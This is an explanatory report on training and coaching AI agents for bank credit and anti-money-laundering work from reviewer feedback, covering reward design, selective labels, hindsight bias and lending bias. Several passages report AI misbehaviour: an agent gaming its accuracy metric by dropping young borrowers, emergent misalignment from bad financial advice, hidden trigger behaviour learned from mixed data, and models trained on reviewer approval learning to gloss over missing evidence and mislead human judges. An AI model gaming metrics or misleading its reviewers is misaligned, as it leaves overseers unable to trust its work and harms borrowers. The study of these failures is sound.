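Before training, they used held-out human grades to check whether the judge ranked good rewrites above bad ones. They don't report how often it agreed with the graders. The same set of 100 also supplied examples for the judge's instructions, so the check was probably less independent than it sounds.

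They then trained the model on 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, or about 632,000 rewrites in total. This is more than 6,000 rewrites for every example a person had graded. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top three search results for 9,000 other questions. It also shows the share of groups in which rewards differed before training.

| Method | Answer in top three | Informative groups |
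|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Trained with a pass-or-fail reward | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Trained with the graded retrieval reward alone | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Trained with the rubric added (best result) | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The reported gain of up to 6% in recall is the six-percentage-point difference between the best rubric version and the pass-or-fail version. But the pass-or-fail version did worse than using the original question, and the best rubric version beat the original question by only about two points. The comparison between rewards also favoured the graded ones, because the researchers replaced uninformative groups in those runs but not in the pass-or-fail run.

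Most of the increase in informative groups came from the graded retrieval score, which needs no expert judgement at run time. The rubric added only about three points, but recall rose above the untrained starting point only when the reward included it. The content of the reward therefore mattered as well as its number of levels.

Training with the rubric also seems to have taught the model something fairly general. When the researchers trained it to get answers into the top ten results and then tested it on the top three, the version without the rubric did three points worse than one trained for the top three, while the versions with the rubric did less than half a point worse. Two judge models that had no part in the training also scored the final answers higher, though by only about 0.1 points out of ten.

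The researchers found that every rewrite failed in about 18% of groups. If only 6.5% of groups had mixed results, every rewrite must have passed in the remaining 75% or so. Most of the wasted effort was therefore on questions the model could already handle.

Vanguard's experiment used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, and criteria that would suit almost any search, so it doesn't show how well 100 examples could capture a compliance officer's judgement. Bansal and colleagues also warn that biases or blind spots in a small group of experts can spread to the trained model and affect which documents users see. If the experts who write a credit rubric overlook one-off sales, the judge can give full marks to thousands of memos that include those sales.

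### A credit system that learns from preferences

One deployed banking system already uses preference training. *ACRM* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Ant International that updates credit scoring models for a commercial bank. These statistical models estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and they become less accurate as borrowers and the economy change. The agent chooses new data, removes unreliable variables, retrains the scoring model and tests it. It doesn't approve or reject loans.

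An early version improved its main accuracy measure by leaving out young borrowers whose behavior was volatile, but the resulting model no longer fitted the people who applied to the bank.

Over the previous year, the bank had recorded its staff's sessions updating these models, and senior modellers had accepted or rejected about 1,200 of them. Liu and colleagues paired sessions that started from similar problems but ended differently. When the modellers had accepted both, Liu and colleagues picked the better one with a formula that gave stability more weight than raw accuracy. This produced about 3,800 pairs for DPO, and training took six hours on eight graphics processors. On 800 other pairs, the model ranked 92% correctly after training, up from 71%.

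The bank then gave its data scientists and the agent the same 18 updates. The researchers also tested the agent with parts removed. Accuracy here means the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well scores separate borrowers who default from those who repay.

| Version | Average days per update | Accuracy compared with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bank staff | 14.3 | – |
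| Agent with fixed rules | 15.8 | −0.009 |
| Agent with rules and examples of past updates | 5.2 | −0.001 |
| The same, with preference training | 1.1 | +0.005 |

The examples of past updates work like a memory store, since the agent looks up the three most similar cases. These examples saved more than ten days and nearly closed the accuracy gap. Preference training saved another four days and made the new models more stable. Liu and colleagues also tried imitation alone, but that version got worse at following instructions after the third round of work.

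Liu and colleagues found that preference training still needed fixed limits, because without them it couldn't reliably stop the agent from improving its metric in unacceptable ways. The agent needed human help with four of the 18 updates, and a person must approve every scoring model before it goes into use.

### When training is worth its cost

A bank should usually start with a memory store, where corrections are quick to add and remove. Training makes more sense when the lesson applies to most cases and experts can recognise good work more easily than they can describe it.

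| Method | What the bank needs | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | One clear correction | Exceptions, and rules that may change |
| Imitation | Many finished outputs that someone has checked | A standard format or procedure |
| Preference pairs | Many good and bad outputs for similar cases | Trade-offs that are hard to write down |
| Reinforcement learning | A tested reward and many practice cases | Long tasks where the agent must recover from its own mistakes |

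Training can take little computing, as it did for ACRM, but collecting enough reliable examples takes much longer. In the earlier example, reviewers made 61 corrections per 1,000 memos. At that rate, the bank would have to process nearly 20,000 memos to collect 1,200 corrections, and almost 400 of those corrections would be wrong.

The bank also can't reliably remove one lesson from the weights, so it should be able to return to an earlier version of the model. It should keep the original examples too, since it will need them again when it changes models. A rule that can change, like the one on checking company owners, belongs in the policy text even if the bank also trains the model on it.

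### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

Training a model on bad examples in one area can make it behave badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Some of their models gave misaligned answers to about 40% of unrelated questions while remaining almost entirely coherent. The financial examples in this research can look like ordinary bad advice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 6,000 questions with answers that suggest, for example, putting emergency savings into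 volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a larger model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in models trained on wrong answers in eight fields, including personal finance. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning could also produce the effect when it rewarded wrong answers.

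Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples were bad, but for code it took 75%. The misalignment was also easy to reverse in their test. Further training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code, though some other unwanted behavior didn't fully return to its original level.

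One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and training on bad advice strengthens the malicious or careless ones. Wang and colleagues found patterns inside the model that fit this explanation, and could make the model behave worse by strengthening them or better by weakening them. The effect also depends on how the training examples are presented. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a test by Betley and colleagues in which training on almost the same insecure code caused little broad misalignment when the code was presented as material for a security course.

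Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 13 harmful training sets. Models trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no effect, which is strong evidence that the bad answers were responsible. But the rates depend heavily on the test questions and on the model judging the answers, so a figure such as 40% doesn't predict what would happen in a bank.

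### How good examples can make bad ones worse

Mixing bad examples with good ones often helps, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found an exception in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). Bad examples that had little effect alone could teach a model a hidden habit once the researchers added similar good examples.

In their clearest test, a model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second model answered Michael in German 72% of the time but still answered everyone else in English.

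When every bad example contains both the task and the name, nothing shows which of them goes with the unusual behavior. The good examples contain the task without the behavior, so the model links the behavior to the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the share of the behavior that gets through:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of bad examples and n_c the number of good ones. q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1, while a and c describe the model's tendency to stay as it was. With a set to 50 and c to 1,500, the 5,000 bad lists alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 good lists of the same kind raises L to 76%. The researchers chose these values to show the general pattern, so the close match with the experiment isn't independent evidence.

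The effect also appeared with harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming small tasks, all under an instruction to do whatever passed the grading program. The model later gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the training examples were bad and the rest were good answers under a normal instruction. Under the normal instruction, the rate was 4.5%, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

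A bank could create similar conditions by accident. If one team's poor memos all carry the same heading, adding good memos from other teams could teach the model to write badly whenever it sees that heading. The bank should therefore test the model after training it on the whole mixture, and include cases with each team's heading. In the German experiment, removing the name stopped the effect, so using one template for all teams might help, though Clarke and colleagues haven't tested this. Their models were small, and they designed their data to produce the effect.

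In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### What ordinary reviewer mistakes do

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data. A reviewer who misses a warehouse sale isn't trying to mislead anyone, and most of the other examples in the bank's data will be right. Such mistakes can clearly make a model less accurate, but there is much less evidence that they make it misbehave more broadly.

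*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested random errors by reversing some labels in a task where models judged whether reviews were positive or negative. One small model got 94% right after training on clean data. With 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels reversed, it got 91%, 82% and 58%. A larger model still got 85% right with 40% reversed. Typing errors in the reviews made almost no difference.

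*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes some researchers' claim that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong labels well. In its tests with genuinely noisy data, two techniques meant to stabilise training did no better than ordinary GRPO.

The closest evidence on harmless mistakes comes from Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026). In *Knowingly Wrong*, they trained a model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, with no harmful content. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, the model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions. After training on the most absurd ones, it did so for more than 60%. The effect was larger when the original model had rated the wrong answers as less likely. Two content filters caught most openly harmful advice but flagged at most 2.2% of a related set of false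 statements.

This suggests that training on plausible mistakes is less dangerous than training on answers the model already has strong evidence against. But the researchers deliberately made every answer in those training sets wrong. Wang and colleagues also trained on ordinary text written by people, and saw broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before the training.

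Training a model on a real rule change could cause a similar problem, because the new rule may contradict what the model has learned as much as a false statement would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test real changes. But for 11 of the 12 false facts they tested, the model became less misaligned when the training examples described a consistent world in which the fact was true than when they came from a model just told to assert it. A bank that trains a model on a rule change should probably include the change's date, reason and consequences in the examples.

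Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Forecasting* that leading models did little better than chance when asked directly to predict misalignment from training data, so a bank can't settle whether its data is safe by asking one. A more structured method did better, relying mainly on whether the data pushed consistently towards bad behavior or just contained scattered errors. This fits the idea that isolated mistakes are less dangerous.

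Reviewers often make systematic mistakes without meaning to. In the earlier example, reviewers missed 18 errors and made 19 false corrections in 1,000 memos, so only 3.7% of the memos had wrong labels. But if 20 of the memos involved a one-off sale and reviewers missed it in 12, 60% of the labels for those memos would be wrong. A model trained on them would probably learn to count such sales as ordinary income. Before training, the bank should recheck a sample of each kind of memo, including those that every reviewer approved.

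## Which errors feedback corrects and which it misses

Coaching can remove an error if reviewers can see it in the agent's output and it comes up often enough for the lesson to matter. House style errors are the easiest to correct. If the agent puts the coverage ratio on page four and the analysts want it in the first line, they will all notice. Feedback also suits errors that reviewers can find by checking the memo against another document, such as a misread policy, a figure that doesn't match its source, or a missing document that the bank's checklist requires.

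| Error | Can a reviewer see it? | Does it recur? | Likely effect of coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| House style | Yes | Often | Removes it quickly |
| Misread policy | Yes, if the policy is clear | Often | Removes it |
| Wrong figure | Yes, by checking the source | Often | Removes repeated causes, such as reading the wrong column, but not random slips |
| Missing required document | Yes, from the checklist | Often | Removes it |
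| Omitted evidence | Seldom | Often | Little |
| Rare case | Sometimes | Seldom | Little, unless someone catches it once and stores the lesson |
| Mistake the experts share | No | Often | Reinforces it |
| Action the reviewer isn't shown | No | Varies | None |

Rare cases are hard to find as well as to learn from. If an error occurs in one memo in 2,000, a random sample of 100 memos has a 5% chance of containing it.

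Mistakes that the experts share are worse, because the usual checks make them look correct. If a bank has taught all its analysts to count asset sales as income, a second analyst will also approve a memo that counts a warehouse sale as income, and the high agreement rate will look like evidence of quality.

A reviewer who reads only the memo also can't object to what the agent did while preparing it, such as overwriting a figure in the loan system. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that a bank may not spot such unexpected actions in real time, and that the problems can compound as the agent keeps working. A program that compares the agent's log with a list of permitted actions would catch some of these actions.

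### Omitted evidence and fluent language

*AMLBench* (2026), a test of money-laundering investigations, shows that a report can look tidy even when evidence is missing. An agent using GPT-6 Astra traced funds through 24 real cryptocurrency cases and retrieved, on average, 84.7% of the transfers that belonged to a case. It retrieved all of them in 14 cases and at least 90% in another four, so it must have averaged less than half in the remaining six.

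The agent then chose which transfers to submit, and in the median case 95% of those it submitted belonged. A reviewer who checked every transfer on such a list would find little to correct and no sign of the missing ones. To find those, the reviewer would have to search the accounts independently, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

Fluent writing can also hide gaps. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, tested 22 models on financial tasks, including questions based on Chinese financial law. On those questions, the models scored 3.24 for correct terminology but 2.86 for following the policy. A model might use "know your customer" correctly but offer a vague goal where the law sets a specific duty. On risk control, the models scored 3.86 for professionalism and 3.51 for coverage, and left out critical points. The researchers call this an illusion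 of regulatory competence.

The gaps in these scores are fairly small, and language models did the scoring, although they agreed reasonably well with three experts (a kappa of 0.74). The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have caused some of the omissions. The strongest models tested were from the GPT-5 generation. Current models probably know the law better, but they also write better, so a reviewer still can't judge their legal reasoning from their prose. A compliance officer can instead list the duties that apply to a case before reading the agent's report, then look for each one in the report.

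A model can also make good loan decisions with weak knowledge of finance. The median model scored about 80 out of 100 on loan decisions but only 44.5 on questions from professional finance exams. Ding and colleagues think the models were mostly matching borrowers' features to likely outcomes. A reviewer who sees several sensible recommendations in a row may therefore trust reasoning that will fail on an unusual borrower.

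### An invented example with 1,000 memos

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 1,000 memos, and 50 contain a material error. Thirty of the errors are visible, such as a figure that contradicts the tax return, and 20 are hidden, such as omitted evidence. Reviewers catch 80% of the visible errors (24) and 20% of the hidden ones (4), for a total of 28. They also wrongly "correct" 2% of the 950 sound memos, or 19.

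So 19 of the 47 corrections, or 40%, are wrong. Reviewers also approve 22 memos that contain an error, and a bank that trains its agent on approved memos will use those 22 as good examples.

Now suppose coaching cuts the visible errors from 30 to six and leaves the hidden ones at 20. The fractions in the table are averages over many batches of 1,000.

| | Before coaching | After coaching | Change |
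|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 30 | 6 | −80% |
| Hidden errors | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| All material errors | 50 | 26 | −48% |
| Errors that reviewers find | 28 | 8.8 | −69% |
| Errors that reviewers approve | 22 | 17.2 | −22% |
| Detection rate | 56% | 34% | |

The coaching has cut the agent's errors by about half. But the bank sees only the errors its reviewers find, so it will believe that errors have fallen by 69%. The credit committee benefits least, because the number of faulty memos that reach it falls by only 22%.

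The detection rate falls although the reviewers are as careful as before, because most of the remaining errors are hard to see. If the bank still uses its old detection rate of 56%, it will estimate a total of about 16 errors (8.8 found ÷ 0.56) instead of 26. It should therefore seed new errors after each round of coaching and measure the detection rate separately for each type of error.

The feedback in a second round of coaching would also be worse, because it would again include about 19 false corrections but only about nine true ones.

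The number of hidden errors may not stay at 20. It could fall if feedback on one omission helps the agent avoid others, or rise because the agent trains on memos that contain hidden errors. An agent that learns from approvals may also learn to hide gaps.

The bank can make some hidden errors visible by having reviewers ask a better question, such as whether any of the cash comes from a one-off sale. If that makes ten of the 20 hidden errors visible, reviewers will find 14.8 errors instead of 8.8, and the detection rate will return to 57%. The bank's records will then show more errors even though the agent is no worse, so a rise in corrections isn't always bad news.

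### Loans that the bank declined

A bank can use repayment records to find its reviewers' mistakes only among the loans it made. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. The judge's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, so those outcomes are not a random sample.

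Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 600, and 30 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5%. The bank's records don't show how many of the 400 declined applicants would have defaulted. If 5% of them would have, the default rate for all 1,000 applicants would be 5%. If 20% would have, another 80 loans would have gone bad and the overall rate would be 11%.

A bank can check a reviewer's corrections to lending decisions only when they lead to a loan. If the reviewer changes the agent's "decline" to "approve", the borrower will eventually repay or default, and the bank can learn whether the correction was right. Changing "approve" to "decline" means there is no loan, so the bank can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid. An overcautious reviewer can therefore keep making the same wrong correction for years.

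An agent or scoring model that learns only from approved loans can reinforce its own mistakes in the same way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical case. A model accepts only one kind of applicant, all of them turn out well, and retraining makes the model favour that kind even more. Its data include no outcomes for the people it rejected, so nothing in the data can correct it.

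More data of the same sort won't solve this. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, proves that even unlimited records can leave the size of a model's worst errors unknown if the bank collects them through the same decisions. Mansouri instead calculates a range by assuming a limit on how different the hidden outcomes are. The limit applies to the odds of default, which are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment:

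1/Γ ≤ (odds among declined applicants) / (odds among similar approved applicants) ≤ Γ

If all 1,000 applicants look alike in the bank's records and the bank sets Γ at 3, the default rate lies between 1.7% and 13.6% among the declined applicants, and therefore between 3.7% and 8.5% among all applicants. The bank has to choose Γ from outside knowledge because it can't tell from its records whether 3 is too low.

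### Partial remedies and what they assume

With reject inference, a bank estimates how declined applicants would have repaid and adds those estimates to its data. Most versions assume that approved and declined applicants with the same recorded facts repay equally often. That assumption fails when a loan officer declined someone because of a phone call that isn't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers with such private information and, without further assumptions, can give only a range of possible results.

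*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested reject inference on small loans made in Spain by the financial technology company Monedo. The data were unusually good because Monedo had also approved 1,967 applicants at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Loans went bad for 39% of the applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way and 66% of those it approved at random. Monedo normally accepted 20–40% of applicants, so these figures imply that roughly 73–84% of the applicants it declined would have had bad loans.

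Correcting for the missing outcomes improved the scoring model only modestly. When the model was trained only on accepted loans, 23.9% of the loans it would have approved went bad. Treating every declined applicant as bad raised this rate to 31.4%. The best method, which the researchers designed, added estimated outcomes for a few carefully chosen applicants and lowered the rate from 23.9% to 22.1%. Only four of the nine corrections they tried ranked above making no correction.

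The correction helped more with testing. Kozodoi and colleagues used an existing model's scores to estimate the chance that a loan to each declined applicant would go bad. They drew possible outcomes from those chances many times and tested the new model on accepted and declined applicants together. This cut the typical error in predicting the bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. In a separate simulation, testing on accepted loans alone predicted a bad rate of 1.4% when the true rate was 21%. The method relies on the old scores being reasonably accurate for declined applicants, although in the simulation even poor scores worked better than ignoring those applicants.

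*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using experts' decisions to estimate missing outcomes in cases where experts consistently make the same choice. This is reasonable if they agree because they are right, but if they share a mistake, the estimated outcomes will contain it too.

Random approvals need fewer assumptions. If the bank in the earlier example approves 50 of its 400 declined applicants at random and ten default, it can estimate a default rate of 20% for all 400, with a plausible range of 11% to 33%. The estimate is reliable only if the selection is random and conditions don't change much afterwards. The bank also has to cover the losses from the ten defaults. That may be acceptable for loans of a few hundred dollars, but few banks would accept it for million-dollar business loans. A bank could limit the experiment to small loans, but the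 result might not hold for large ones.

A bank can learn more from each outcome by choosing which ones to look for. Mansouri's experiments used loans whose repayments were known but temporarily hidden. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty when the method chose the most informative ones. Revealing the same share at random removed 16%. A declined loan has no repayment record to reveal. A bank might learn how the applicant repaid another lender, but that loan may have differed in size, price or purpose.

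Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The lenient officer approves 800, and 80 default. The strict officer approves 600, and 45 default. The bank takes the lenient officer's 800 loans, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 200 that the agent rates as riskiest. If 30 of the remaining 600 defaulted, the agent has picked better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

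This comparison works even if the officers used facts that aren't in the records. But it requires applications to be assigned to officers at random, so a bank that gives its hardest applications to senior officers can't use it directly. It also provides no information about the 200 applicants that the lenient officer declined, so the bank can't test an agent that would have approved some of them.

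### Cleared alerts and reports without replies

Compliance work has a similar gap. When an investigator clears an alert, the bank usually stops looking, so it seldom finds out if the customer was laundering money after all. If the bank coaches its agent on past decisions, the agent will treat the cleared alert as an example of innocent activity.

A system can produce mostly useful alerts and still miss cases that its reviewers never see. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts carry criminals' money. In its first month of live use, 89% of its alerts were productive, compared with 61% for the older rules. That saves the three analysts a lot of wasted work. But the percentage counts only the alerts they saw, and the system could have raised it by flagging only the most obvious accounts.

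A bank could reopen some cleared alerts at random, much as a lender can approve some declined applicants. Suppose it cleared 900 alerts and nine of them involved laundering. A random sample of 100 would include none of the nine more than a third of the time, so the bank would need a large sample or several rounds. A second investigator might also miss what the first one missed, especially if the evidence is at another bank.

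A report to the authorities doesn't prove laundering either. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, point out in *AMLgentex* that these reports often contain unverified suspicions. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) trains models on insurance claims under Norwegian law and labels a case as laundering if the insurer sent a report. A model trained this way learns which cases investigators report, so it will also miss any kind of laundering they habitually overlook.

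Banks seldom hear whether the reports they file are useful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that most law enforcement agencies didn't keep the data FinCEN needed to give banks comprehensive feedback. The Justice Department has since acted on both of GAO's recommendations, and its next annual report included more statistics.

The published figures are still mostly totals. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year. Of the investigations the Internal Revenue Service's criminal division opened, 11.7% began with a report that the Bank Secrecy Act requires, usually a suspicious activity report. That percentage shows that some reports matter a great deal, but a compliance officer can't use it to tell an agent which of last month's reports were good.

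A study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, found that about 4% of more than 640,000 reports filed in 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The others may still have been useful, since a report can help an investigator who never contacts the bank. Agencies searched the data nearly 64 million times in fiscal 2025.

Reviewers also have an incentive to prefer too many reports to too few. Jim Richards, who used to run Wells Fargo's anti-money-laundering work, told Butler in *More SARs, not better ones* that nobody has got into trouble for filing too many reports. Banks do face penalties for missing or late ones. Reviewers will therefore be quicker to correct an agent for closing a doubtful alert than for reporting a harmless customer. Coaching on those corrections would probably make the agent report more, and the bank would have little evidence of whether the extra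 reports helped anyone.

Congress wanted more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement when it changed anti-money-laundering law in 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). But the consultancy K2 Integrity notes that FinCEN's 2026 proposal doesn't cover greater openness about how agencies use the reports banks file.

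### Outcomes that arrive late

Even when a bank learns the outcome of a loan, it may learn too late to coach the agent that did the work. Suppose 5% of a group of loans will default within five years, but only 1% in the first year. A bank that judges its new agent after 12 months will see a default rate of 1%. If it compares that with the 5% rate on its staff's older loans, the agent will look five times as good only because its loans are newer. The bank should compare loans of the same age, made in similar economic conditions.

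Early outcomes also give a biased picture of what goes wrong. A borrower who lied about income may default within months, while one whose business is slowly failing may take years. An agent that learns from the earliest defaults will learn more about quick failures than slow ones.

The bank can use an earlier sign of trouble, such as the three months of missed payments in the Monedo data. This gives feedback sooner, but some of those borrowers recover, and others who showed no early sign get into trouble later. The bank may change the agent's model and instructions several times before the final outcomes are known. It should keep each memo with the evidence the agent saw, so that it can test the current version on the same case.

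Evidence about an alert can also arrive after an analyst has labelled it. The analysts in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* noticed that some accounts behaved suspiciously before much money had moved. They suggested watching these accounts for a few weeks, because bad activity often appeared in that time. If an analyst closes such an alert as a false alarm on the first day, the bank should be able to change the label later.

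### Hindsight in labels

Knowing the outcome can also make feedback worse. Suppose a borrower sells most of its goods to one large customer. The agent notes this, judges the customer financially sound on the evidence in the file, and recommends the loan. Eight months later the customer unexpectedly goes bankrupt and the borrower defaults. A reviewer who knows this may mark the agent's memo as wrong for underestimating the risk.

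The label is unfair if no careful analyst could have predicted the bankruptcy from the file. Coaching the agent on that label could teach it to oppose every borrower with a large customer, including many who would repay. A borrower can also repay a loan after the agent got the coverage ratio wrong, and a reviewer who knows about the repayment may let the error pass.

At a default rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 loans go bad, but some of those loans were reasonable when the bank made them because it had priced in the risk. The bank should therefore label each old case with both its outcome and whether the memo was sound on the evidence available at the time. Reviewers should judge the memo without knowing the outcome, using a file that contains only what existed on the day of the decision. They should also see a mix of repaid and defaulted loans, or they will guess that every loan they review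 went bad.

The second label is better for correcting individual memos, but the first is still useful across many loans. If borrowers that rely on one large customer default much more often than the agent predicts, the agent is underestimating that risk, even if every memo looked reasonable.

### Past lending bias

Experts' old decisions can carry unfair treatment into a new agent. Sachan, Almaghrabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration to Mitigate Decision Noise in Financial Underwriting* that underwriters' past judgements become the labels used to train and test algorithms. In their case study at a specialist lender, they compared underwriters' decisions with estimates based on the data to find inconsistent decisions. They recommend this kind of audit before a firm spends heavily on AI.

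An audit of consistency can miss a bias that every underwriter shares. Suppose 500 equally creditworthy businesses apply from each of two districts, and a bank's underwriters approve 350 from the north and 250 from the south. An agent that learns from those decisions will tend to favour the north. The same underwriters will then find little to correct in its memos, because its recommendations match their own.

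The bank doesn't see this harm because it observes repayment only for the applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels. It never learns that the extra 100 southern businesses it rejected would have repaid as often as the northern ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that testing a lending model on approved applicants can misstate its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

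 The reason, according to the same 2025 paper, is that the approved group differs from the full set of applicants.

Rejecting an applicant can also keep their credit record weak. In the lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), an applicant's credit score rises after a repaid loan, falls after a default and stays the same after a rejection, so someone with a low score can raise it only by getting a loan and repaying it. Other people never appear in the records. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) gives the example of rural residents who may have no bank account because there is no branch or agent nearby.

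A bank can look for signs of bias in its own results. If approved southern businesses default less often than approved northern ones, the officers may have held southern applicants to a stricter standard. This isn't proof, since the two groups may differ in other ways. The bank may not know which groups its applicants belong to. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), for example, had to infer borrowers' race and gender to audit a financial technology lender.

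*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that a difference between groups may be real or may come from biased labels, and that the data look the same either way, so a bank can't tell which it is from records alone. It can get better evidence by giving officers copies of the same application with only the district changed, without telling them about the test, and doing the same with the agent. If both approve the copy with the northern district more often, the bank needs to correct its officers' standard before it uses their feedback to coach the agent.

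## What happens when training rewards whatever reviewers approve

If a bank trains its agent to win reviewers' approval, errors that reviewers miss can become more common. When the reviewer's verdict is the only reward, the agent learns to write more of the kinds of memo that reviewers approve. These are usually the better memos, because reviewers reject a lot of bad work. But where reviewers approve a worse memo more often than a better one, training favours the worse memo.

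### A worked example

Suppose a borrower has sold a warehouse and the sale agreement is missing from the file. The agent's memo can flag the gap, or gloss over it by saying that asset sales were in line with expectations. Reviewers approve 70% of the memos that flag the gap, because some reviewers send the memo back until the document arrives. They approve 85% of the memos that gloss over it, because those look finished. Before training, the agent glosses over such gaps 10% of the time.

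Reinforcement learning on a language model usually maximises

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the price of moving. The model that does best on this measure follows a simple rule:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

With the approval rates as rewards and β at 0.05, memos that flag the gap get a weight of 0.9 × exp(14) and memos that gloss over it get 0.1 × exp(17). Since exp(17) is about 20 times exp(14), the ratio of the weights is 0.9 to 2.0, and the share of memos that gloss over the gap rises from 10% to about 69%.

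| β | Memos that gloss over the gap | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 71.5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 72.0% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 75.0% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 80.4% |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 84.9% |

With β at 0.05, the bank sees approval rise by nine percentage points even though the memos have got worse. This doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone, because it already showed both behaviors and training strengthened the one that received slightly more reward.

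The formula describes where training ends up if it runs long enough. The developers of a model called Beam adapted an equation from population genetics to predict the path, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

growth in log-odds ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show a behavior, and its log-odds are log(π/(1 − π)). The behavior's reward advantage, measured in standard deviations, is g, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. At the same advantage, a habit found in 10% of attempts grows about nine times as fast as one found in 1%. The developers more accurately predicted how behaviors would change when they used both the starting share and the reward advantage. A bank could estimate both before training by counting how often its agent glosses over gaps and comparing approval rates for attempts that do and don't.

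### Reviewers who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which predicts people's ratings.

The researchers trained two small models. One was given questions about long passages, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. The other model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated reviewers. People in a pilot had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward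 if it passed the two easiest tests in the official set, which had 34 tests on average.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

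| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simulated reviewers | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it. With the task-specific reward, readers ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

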